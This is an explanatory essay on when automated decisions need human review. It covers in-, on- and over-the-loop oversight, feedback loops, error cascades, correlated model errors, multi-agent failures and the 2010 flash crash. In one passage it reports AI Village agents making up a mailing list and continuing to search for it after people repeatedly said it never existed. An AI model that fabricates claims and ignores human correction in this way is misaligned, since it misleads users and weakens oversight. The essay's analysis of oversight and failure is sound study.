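# Human oversight of automated decisions: when programs can run alone and when people must review them

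## What human oversight of automated decisions is

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people watch what a program decides, judge whether the result is acceptable, and change or stop it if it is not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. Under that definition, an organisation has to assign oversight to someone deliberately, and oversight is effective only so far as it makes harm rarer or less severe. Programs now set prices, trade shares, screen job applicants and award welfare benefits, often faster than staff could check each case, so organisations have to choose which decisions people review.

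Suppose an online shop runs two programs, and each gets 1% of its decisions wrong. One tags product photographs with words such as "shoe" or "red". The other sets prices, partly based on the prices that competitors' programs have posted. Out of 10,000 photographs, the tagging program gives 100 a wrong tag. If a red shoe is tagged "brown", a few customers miss it until somebody notices and an employee fixes the tag, but the number of wrong tags doesn't grow past 100 over the following week.

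The pricing program also starts with 100 wrong prices out of 10,000. But a competitor's program reads a price that is far too low and undercuts it, and the shop's program reads the competitor's new price and goes lower again. By this point both programs are working as designed, each responding to a price it has read correctly. This is a feedback loop, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a process whose outputs return to it as inputs; here the loop runs through another company. Customers meanwhile buy at the wrong price, and the shop cannot easily recover goods it has shipped. The shop's two programs have the same error rate per decision, so the shop cannot use that rate to tell which one needs watching.

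### The programs

Both are *automated decision systems*, meaning programs, with or without machine learning, whose output decides or strongly influences what happens. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similarly broad view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and includes systems that only follow fixed rules.

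The words "strongly shapes" matter because many programs formally only advise. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but observers had the impression that they frequently followed the tool. The Durham account includes no count of how often officers departed from the score. When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it decided alone.

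An *AI agent* is a program built on a language model that plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser, observes the result and repeats. Bengio and colleagues note that agents can create files, act on websites and delegate tasks to other agents with little or no human oversight. An agent's action changes the situation it faces next, so an early mistake can affect every later step, whereas a photo tagger produces one output and stops.

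Agents also change who does the overseeing. Developers often design them to ask the user for approval as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer. The person who wants the task finished is also expected to delay it when it needs checking. In January 2026, Singapore's government issued a framework specifically for agents. It asks organisations to limit agents' powers and keep humans accountable at critical points, according to *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (Human Resources Online, 2026).

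### Where the person stands

A human *in the loop* must approve a decision before it takes effect, so a rejected decision leaves nothing to undo. The person reviews one case at a time, usually with the program's recommendation attached. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses and then makes the final one. According to PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the program must give the person enough information to make an informed choice, such as the factors it used and their weights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks this as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one in which people start rubber-stamping decisions when cases come too fast.

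With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches its decisions, or only its alarms, and can halt it, take over or override a decision. Stepping in doesn't undo decisions that have already taken effect. Someone has to reverse those separately, which is easy for an order that hasn't shipped and hard for one that has. The weak point is that people tend to stop paying attention when they watch a system that mostly works. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, monitoring also needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. For example, a sudden price cut may be a mistake or a sale, and the two look alike on a dashboard.

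People *over the loop* set goals and limits before the system runs, then review totals, trends and error rates days or weeks later. They can tighten a limit, retrain the program or withdraw it, but for a decision already made they can usually only offer a remedy. Gaube and colleagues describe something close to this as systemic oversight, in which, for example, a designer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy across many tasks and eventually retrains the system. This kind of oversight scales well, but the people doing it notice harm to individuals late.

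Sometimes a program makes too many decisions for people to review each one. Grab, a ride-hailing company, told the PDPC that it makes over 5,000 trip allocations every minute. If each review took ten seconds, checking them all would require more than 800 people working at once. Grab lets the program allocate trips alone and continuously reviews how the model performs. It also judged that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life.

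One system can have people in all three positions. In the shop, managers could set minimum and maximum prices, an analyst could watch the changes during the day, and any change above a certain size could wait for approval.

Sources use these terms differently, which causes confusion. The PDPC uses "over the loop" as another name for "on the loop" and classes Grab's program as "out of the loop", although Grab's reviews would put people over the loop in the sense given above. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), see a difference in kind between being in the loop and being on the loop. On their account, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) sets out, a person in the loop is constitutive because the process yields no output without her contribution. A person on the loop is corrective because she stands outside the normal causal chain and can prevent,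 modify or override its output. On this view, only the person on the loop is doing oversight in the strict sense. An employee who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day is part of the process, and somebody else may need to oversee the employee and the program together.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the example of a lift. Nobody is in the loop if the task is only to move the car to the requested floor, but every passenger is if the task includes choosing the floor. A company's claim to have a human in the loop is therefore not very informative unless the company specifies which decision it means.

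### What the person is for

An organisation can have different reasons for putting a person in a given position. The three law professors list nine, which can overlap, and several have nothing to do with accuracy.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adapt a general result to an unusual case, or counter bias | A physician adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient refuses one |
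| Resilience | Act as backup, or shut the system down, when it fails | A pilot takes over from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons to those whom the decision affects | An official explains why a prisoner will not get parole |
| Dignitary | Show respect by not leaving a weighty decision about a person to a machine | A judge passes sentence |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | A physician makes the final decision after reading software's advice |
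| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | A reviewer's presence ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A person has to approve individual high-speed trades |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Fighter pilots resist replacement by drones |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's data and translates the result |

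These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Crootof and colleagues observe that someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the program reached them, but no power to change them. A "liability sponge", a person whose function is to take the blame, may need only to be present.

MIDAS, a program used by Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. If they did not answer, it charged them and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong. This was not a controlled comparison, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so human review may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the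 44% error rate shows that adding a reviewer did not solve the problem.

A clerk at the agency's counter who could see and explain which records the program had used, but could not cancel a charge, would have served the justificatory role well. A claimant would have learned from her why the agency accused him and could have prepared an appeal. But she could not have corrected errors, so the agency would have gone on taking his wages. An auditor who samples closed cases and can switch the program off can stop the errors, but she does not give claimants reasons.

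Friction is more important than its place in the list suggests, at least where programs react to one another. An employee who holds every price change for an hour gives a competitor's program fewer wrong prices to copy and gives somebody else time to notice the errors, even if she doesn't know which prices are wrong.

### Connections and stakes

*Coupling* is the degree to which one program's decision changes what another program does or the situation it faces. The photo tagger has almost none, while the pricing program has a lot because its competitors' programs use its output as part of their input.

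Coupling depends on how a program is used, so it can change while the program stays the same. If the shop later connects the tags to a program that blocks restricted goods, or to an agent that orders stock, wrong tags will start to cause mistaken blocks and orders. An assessment that rightly cleared the tagger last year is then out of date, even though the tagger's code hasn't changed.

Automated decisions can also have a combined effect without programs exchanging data directly. The PDPC describes a stock recommendation algorithm that many investors adopt. Each recommendation may be reasonable for the person who gets it, but if enough people make similar trades at once, the whole market becomes more volatile.

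The *stakes* of a decision are the harm it can do if it is wrong. They depend on how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can reverse it. A medical diagnosis has much higher stakes than a clothing recommendation. Stakes and coupling vary separately. A diagnostic program that advises one doctor about one patient has hardly any coupling but can do grave harm, while a trivial error in a widely used data feed can reach hundreds of other programs.

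Singapore's framework sorts decisions by the probability and severity of harm to the individual or organisation that the decision is about. It also mentions reversibility and the feasibility of human involvement. In the stock example, market volatility affects everyone else, and although the framework mentions that risk, its probability and severity ratings don't cover it.

This suggests that oversight should depend on a decision's consequences and the program's connections, not on the mere fact that a program made the decision. Under this rule, the tagger can run alone while the pricing program needs limits and monitoring, even if the tagger uses more sophisticated machine learning. The rule would fail if organisations could not see the connections in time to act on them, or if isolated, low-stakes programs did as much damage as connected ones.

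Some people also object to the rule on principle. They hold that letting a machine make a weighty decision offends the dignity of the person concerned, however accurate the machine is. Crootof and colleagues grant this some force in criminal sentencing, where the value of a human judge might justify keeping one even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. They do not think it applies when an automated defence system shoots down a missile. It seems reasonable for a defender of the rule to count an affront to dignity as a consequence, but then the measured error rate is no longer enough to determine whether a person should decide.

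### The person who cannot oversee

The main doubt about human oversight is that a person can be present and still be unable to oversee the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts four conditions for oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The system must offer a way to intervene, and the person must have the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role.

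Any of these can be missing even when staff have formal authority to override a program. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported. Staff could in theory reject a faulty debt notice, but they were given targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

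Sometimes a human reviewer has too little time to act. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen known cases in which Tesla's Autopilot switched off and returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. Even a reviewer with time and authority may accept a wrong recommendation despite conflicting evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

An overseer who lacks the power to intervene can be worse than none. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it. The illusion can also weaken other safeguards, because an organisation that expects its reviewers to catch mistakes has less reason to test the program thoroughly. The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists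 had neither the time nor enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

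## How programs that work alone can fail together

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and came to believe that some technologies make accidents inevitable, however careful the staff are. He had nuclear reactors and chemical plants in mind, but his two main ideas also apply to programs that affect one another.

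### Complexity and tight coupling

*Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or immediately understand. *Tight coupling* means the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly changes the others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain both ideas in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* before criticising how Perrow used them.

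People can usually cope with one of these properties alone. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled, but anyone can see what will happen if the first one falls, and can remove one beforehand. A large university is complex, but if two departments' rules clash, the staff have weeks to sort it out. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the effects spread before the operators understand them. He called the result a system accident or "normal accident". By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from how the system is built, even though they may be rare.

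Perrow argued that adding backups and safety devices to prevent such failures makes the system more complex and encourages people to take more risks. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a complex, tightly coupled system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

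A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. Karlene Roberts, one of its members, recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the work began in the mid-1980s with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. The researchers credited the good record to four habits: everyone agrees that safety matters as much as performance, staff share a culture of reliability that lets them make local decisions within central rules, the organisation learns from near misses, and it keeps plenty of backups. If they are right, the way people organise work can prevent accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

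Dulac and colleagues reject both positions. They point out that designers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled. Controllers work in separate sectors with limited handovers, and aircraft fly far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it causes harm. In peacetime, aircraft carriers can delay or divert a landing. So the Berkeley cases show that loosely coupled systems can be safe, which Perrow never denied. They also argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or decouple its parts, and none of these needs to add complexity.

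The air traffic example suggests that this position is stronger, because both schools can attribute the good record to slack in the system, even though they disagree about whether skilled staff could do without it. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is also hard to test, since thirty years without one could mean that a system is safe or that its accident hasn't happened yet.

Perrow concentrated on failures that combine. Dulac and colleagues add that an accident can also happen when every part works but the parts interact unsafely, which matters even more for programs. This, or something close to it, can happen with automated decisions in at least four ways.

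### Feedback: the $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on fruit flies. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies were priced at over $1.7 million and $2.1 million. Eisen watched the prices for the next week and described his observations in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

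Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook's price is P, then after one full round it is

P × 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 × P.

The price therefore rises by about 27% a day and doubles roughly every three days. On the second day of watching, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate bring it to about $23.7 million, which matches the peak he recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. If the loop had started from $134.97, it would have taken 51 rounds to reach the peak, which means nobody at either company would have looked at the price for about seven weeks.

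Each rule makes some sense alone. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to sell the book for enough to cover buying it from someone else. He inferred the rules from the posted prices, so the motives are speculation, but the multipliers fit his figures closely.

The price grows every round if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, stays the same if it is exactly 1, and shrinks if it is below 1. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the product would have been 0.9983 × 0.9983, or about 0.9966, and the price would have halved after 204 rounds. That would take nearly seven months at one round a day, but less than three and a half hours if the programs repriced once a minute.

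The booksellers' loop had hardly any interactive complexity, and at one round a day it wasn't very tightly coupled either. Someone with a calculator could have predicted it, and there was plenty of time to step in. It continued because neither seller had set a sensible upper limit on its prices or was paying attention. It did little damage, because an absurdly high price puts buyers off. A loop that pushes prices down, like the one between the shop and its competitor, attracts buyers and can make the seller lose money on every sale.

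### Cascades: how far one error spreads

A feedback loop involves the same few programs, but an error can also spread to others in a *cascade*, where one wrong action causes further wrong actions. For example, a wrong stock figure can lead to a wrong order, which leads to a wrong delivery and a wrong payment.

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of further wrong actions that one wrong action directly causes. Epidemiologists use the same idea for the number of people one patient infects. If R is 0.5, a hundred wrong actions directly cause fifty more, which cause twenty-five more, and so on.

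Let T be the expected total number of wrong actions in a chain, including the one that started it. The first wrong action causes R others on average, and each of these starts a chain of its own with the same expected total, T. So, as long as R is below 1,

T = 1 + R × T, which gives T = 1/(1 − R).

At R = 0.5, the expected total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. The earlier photo tagger has an R of about zero, so its 100 wrong tags cause almost no further errors. If the pricing program has an R of 0.9, its 100 wrong prices lead to about 1,000 wrong actions in total.

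At R = 1, each wrong action causes one more on average, so the average total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. Every chain still dies out by chance eventually, but a few last long enough to make the average infinite. When R is above 1, each step is on average larger than the last. With R = 1.5, the tenth step after the original error contains about 58 wrong actions on average, and the running total is about 171. Many chains still die out early, but the others keep growing until they run out of things to affect or somebody stops them. The formula no longer applies when R is above 1. At R = 1.5, for example, it gives a meaningless total of −2.

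If reviewers stop a share c of wrong actions before they cause others, R falls to R × (1 − c). If R was 1.25, stopping one wrong action in five lowers it to 1, and stopping any more makes the expected total finite. Below 1, a small reduction in R prevents the most wrong actions when R is close to 1. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total, from 10 to 5, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 prevents less than a fifth of a wrong action per chain.

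R is still a simplification. It doesn't measure how fast errors spread, and a chain with one step a day leaves far more time for review than a chain with one step a second. R also falls over time when few unaffected programs remain, and rises when an organisation connects more programs to the one that makes mistakes. It is hard to measure because logs rarely show which error caused which.

A small cascade occurred in AI Village, an experiment in which the organisation AI Digest gave four AI agents a computer each and a shared group chat. The agents ran mostly by themselves for two hours a day, with the goal of holding an event for 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. It told another agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the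 file and saved an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. One agent tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk.

The agents' stored notes seem to have kept the error going. AI Digest reports that o3 often made things up, while the other agents tended to take claims at face value and record them in their notes. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Asterisk's discussion of the same experiment, attributes the problem to agents repeatedly summarising earlier work. After enough summaries, only the conclusion is left, with nothing to show that it never had a source, and the next agent takes it as given.

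Not everything spread this way. Another agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, emailed the others a picture it had made for the event, and none of them used it. AI Digest says it doesn't yet know why some things spread and others don't. This was a single episode that involved models from the first half of 2025 and wasted a few hours of work, so we can't infer from it how common such cascades are. But it shows a weakness of on-the-loop oversight. The people watching spotted the error and pointed it out, but the correction still took days to reach every place where the agents had stored the mistake.

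### Correlated errors: many programs wrong at once

Programs can also fail together without affecting one another, through *correlated errors*. If a thousand shops buy the same pricing program, or different programs that rely on the same faulty data, the programs may all make the same mistake at the same time.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an organisation makes N decisions, and the loss from each has a standard deviation of s, which measures how much it typically varies around its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two losses. It is 0 if the losses have no linear relation to each other and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of a sum consists of the variance of each item plus the covariance of each ordered pair. There are N items that each contribute s², and N × (N − 1) ordered pairs that each contribute ρ × s². So the variance of the total loss is

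N·s²·(1 + (N − 1)·ρ).

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. The table applies the formula to 10,000 decisions. Its last two columns are based on an assumed error rate of 1% and a loss of one unit for each wrong decision.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the total loss | Expected wrong decisions | Standard deviation in wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100s | 100 | about 10 |
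| 0.01 | about 1,005s | 100 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | about 3,164s | 100 | about 315 |
| 1 | 10,000s | 100 | about 995 |

The expected number of errors is 100 in every row. With no correlation, an organisation that makes 10,000 decisions a day can expect about 80 to 120 errors on most days and hire enough reviewers to deal with them. With a correlation of 1, it has no errors on 99 days out of 100 and 10,000 errors on the remaining day. A reviewer who had worked there for two months might well have seen no errors and concluded that the program was perfect.

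Making more decisions doesn't remove the risk from correlated losses. At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the average loss over 10,000 decisions is about as uncertain as the average over ten independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, which an organisation could easily overlook, makes the standard deviation of the total loss about ten times what it would be if the decisions were independent.

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main arguments. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that monoculture can leave employers worse off as a group, because they all make the same mistakes about applicants and the best candidates are less likely to get hired. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues were concerned in 2022 that if every employer uses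 the same program, an applicant whom it misjudges gets rejected everywhere. They also proposed that models built from shared components would produce more similar results.

Even if organisations use different models, they can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the set answered by 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the set answered by 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

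Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for company, architecture and size where they had the data. One pair of models, from Google and Writer, agreed on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them. So an organisation that replaces two models with more accurate ones will have fewer errors, but the new models may share a larger proportion of them.

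These percentages measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. ρ also depends on how often they are wrong at the same time, so putting 0.6 into the variance formula as ρ would be a mistake. The answer keys also have flaws. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare among the more than 12,000 asked, so they probably explain only a small part of the agreement.

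A later test suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a legal question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. This undermines the common safeguard of asking several models and taking the majority answer. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but that answer didn't always win the vote.

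Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its program ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random and independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable, so error may not explain the whole gap.

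The simulation also produced evidence that monoculture can have benefits. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of the researchers, had earlier predicted that it could help applicants on average. Employers still have to fill their posts, so a similar number of people get jobs, and those whom the shared program favours can choose among several offers. In the simulated market, applicants who found a job got one higher on their list when all employers used the same model. Employers did best with the latest models, whose errors were more alike than those of random models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Whether monoculture is harmful therefore depends partly on who bears the errors, since every employer may reject a capable applicant for the same bad reason even when the average match improves.

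### One signal, one resource

Programs can cause harm together even if none of them makes an error, as in the earlier example of many investors following one stock recommendation algorithm.

Suppose 1,000 trading programs each hold shares worth $100,000, and each has a rule to sell if the price drops by 5%. For one investor this is a reasonable way to limit losses, and a sale of $100,000 barely affects the price. But if the price drops by 5%, all 1,000 programs try to sell at once, and there may not be buyers for $100 million worth of shares near the current price. Each program followed its rule correctly, but its designer hadn't accounted for the other 999 doing the same thing.

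Using different rules sometimes helps. If the programs sell at drops of 5%, 6%, 7% and so on, fewer of them act at the same moment. But if each group's sales push the price down by another 1%, they trigger the next group, and the programs sell one group after another instead of all at once. In the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, automated selling interacted with falling prices in a similar way.

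A shared resource can fail for the same reason. For example, a server might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 800, two from each of 400 programs. As a precaution, each program sends two more requests in the next second whenever one fails. If the server stops for one second, all 800 requests fail, so in the next second the programs send 1,600 repeats plus their usual 800, or 2,400 in all. The server handles 1,000 and the other 1,400 fail. The programs then send 3,600 requests in the following second, and 2,600 of those fail. The server is working again, but the repeated requests keep it overloaded.

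If only one of these programs were connected, the same interruption would produce six requests in the next second, and the server would answer them all. The retry rule causes a failure here because 400 programs follow it at once. An organisation can only see this by comparing total demand with total capacity, and each program's owner may know neither.

### When language models work in teams

Developers increasingly split a task among several AI agents, for example one that plans a piece of software, one that writes it and one that tests it. The different kinds of failure can occur together in such a group, because the agents use each other's output, often run on the same model and share the same files.

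Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied logs from teams of language-model programs. Six human experts read the logs and sorted the failures into 14 types. To check that the types were clear, three of the experts independently labelled some of the same logs, and they agreed closely after several rounds of revision. The researchers then used a language model to label a larger collection, which grew to 1,642 logs from seven systems.

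About 44% of the failures came from how people had designed the system, for example with unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 32% arose between agents, when one withheld information another needed, ignored what another had told it, or went ahead without asking for a missing detail. The remaining 24% or so were failures of checking, in which the agents stopped too early or approved a wrong result. In an earlier version of the study, with just over 200 logs, the share of failures between agents was 37%, so the proportions depend to some extent on the sample.

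The 32% figure probably overstates how much goes wrong purely through interaction. The category includes cases in which an agent's action does not match its own stated reasoning, which a single agent could do by itself. The study also used older models, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3, and better models may well avoid some of these mistakes. But Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone won't be enough. They cite Perrow's point that an organisation of capable people can still fail badly if its structure is poor.

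*ToMAS* (2026), which reviews comparisons between teams of agents and simpler set-ups, gives some support for this. At the same cost, the simpler set-up generally did as well or better. Since both set-ups have access to comparable models, this result is hard to explain if the model's ability is the only bottleneck, and easier to explain if coordination itself creates errors.

Adding another agent to check the work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked one after another. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the team made a confident forecast based on very little evidence. In another case, the agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These individual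 cases don't show how often such failures happen, but they resemble the AI Village episode, where a claim gained credibility as it passed from one agent to the next.

Agents also fail differently when they work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the teams in Cemri's study shared a coordinator and a workspace. When agents represent different clients and keep private information, some of the failures on Cemri's list, such as losing a shared conversation history, no longer arise. Others have to be judged differently. Withholding information is a mistake within a team, for example, but it is part of an agent's job when the information is its client's maximum price and the other agent represents the seller.

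### Why testing each program separately is not enough

A normal test gives a program an input and checks the output. For profnath's program, the tester might enter a competitor's price of $100 and confirm that the program returns $99.83. Both this program and bordeebook's would pass such a test. But because the tester holds the competitor's price fixed, the test can't reveal the feedback loop, which appears only when each program's price changes in response to the other's.

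The same limitation affects the other mechanisms. R depends on what other programs do with an error, so nobody can measure it by examining only the program that made the error. Testing a retry rule on one program doesn't show what will happen when 400 programs use it. Testing each program's error rate separately doesn't show whether their errors coincide.

This last problem is serious when one program is supposed to check another. Suppose the shop adds a second program to check its prices, and each program gets 1% of prices wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only about one price in 10,000. If they always make mistakes on the same prices, both will be wrong on 100 in 10,000, and the check will catch nothing. Testing each program separately would show 99% accuracy in either case. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one language model to grade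 others. The grader overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, and that information about the joint effects has to reach someone who can act on it. Some of these checks are fairly easy to do. An organisation can run its programs together on past data and let each respond to the others. It can also give two models the same questions and count how often both fail on the same question. Kim and colleagues note that the public results used to rank individual models already contain the data for such comparisons, although few people have used them this way.

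Testing programs together is much harder when they belong to different companies. Profnath could not have tested its program against bordeebook's without knowing that bordeebook's existed. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. They distinguish systems that one organisation governs entirely, platforms where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments such as the internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A company can insist on a joint test in its own system and may be able to negotiate one on a shared platform, but on the open internet it may not know whose programs are responding to its own.

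Even a thorough joint test would cover only the combinations that somebody thought to try, which is Perrow's point about complexity. Dulac and colleagues sensibly reply that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Profnath could have stopped the loop by setting a maximum price of $500 for an ordinary textbook, even without knowing bordeebook's rule.

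## What people could do in four failures of interacting systems

The booksellers' price loop ran for weeks and did little damage. Four other failures did far more damage, and investigators have established in some detail what the people involved could see at the time and what they did. Two happened in share trading, one in aviation and one during a test of AI agents. People had between half a minute and several weeks to act, and having more time did not always help.

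### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon, an American mutual fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. There were 75,000 contracts to sell. The main account of what followed is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the two agencies that regulate American futures and securities, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to a summary in the trade magazine FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sent orders equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

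Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth and the volume rises to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though nobody new wants to buy.

Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had shrunk from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, at first bought some of the contracts the fund was selling. They held about 3,300 by 2:41, then sold about 2,000 of them within three minutes. They also traded heavily with one another, which raised the volume and caused the fund's program to sell faster. Arbitrage programs, which profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall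 to the stock market.

The E-Mini's price fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. Shortly before 2:45:28 it fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds, and buy orders shrank to $58 million. High-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in that time but increased their holdings by only about 200.

At 2:45:28 a program at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, without any person deciding to do so. The chairman of the CFTC told a hearing soon afterwards that the program does this when orders could set off a cascade and move the price beyond a set amount, and that the pause lets new orders come in. When trading resumed, more people wanted to buy, and the price steadied and then rose. Five seconds was hardly enough time for anyone to work out what was wrong, but it was enough for some traders and programs to place new orders. We can't be sure that the pause caused the recovery, since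 the low prices might have attracted buyers anyway.

People had a larger part in what happened to individual shares, which went through a separate crisis from about 2:45 until about 3:00. Many firms' trading programs had shut down automatically because of the sharp price moves, and staff had to decide whether to carry on trading. They had to judge whether the prices were data errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, and whether their own systems could handle the volume. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. A few firms went back to trading by hand but could manage only a small number of securities. Others offered worse prices or stopped bidding.

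Each firm that withdrew was being careful, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had hardly any buyers, and people traded at prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices. The exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas a firm that stopped alone removed its bids while others kept trading.

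The fund company had much more time before it started the program. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists other options it had, such as handing the sale to a broker or managing it by hand. Within the previous year, the company had taken five hours to complete a sale at least as large, partly by hand. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

The cause is still disputed. The agencies' staff named the fund's sale as the main trigger. CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, objected that the fund had a legitimate reason to sell and that its orders made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit" and stressed how closely the markets depended on one another.

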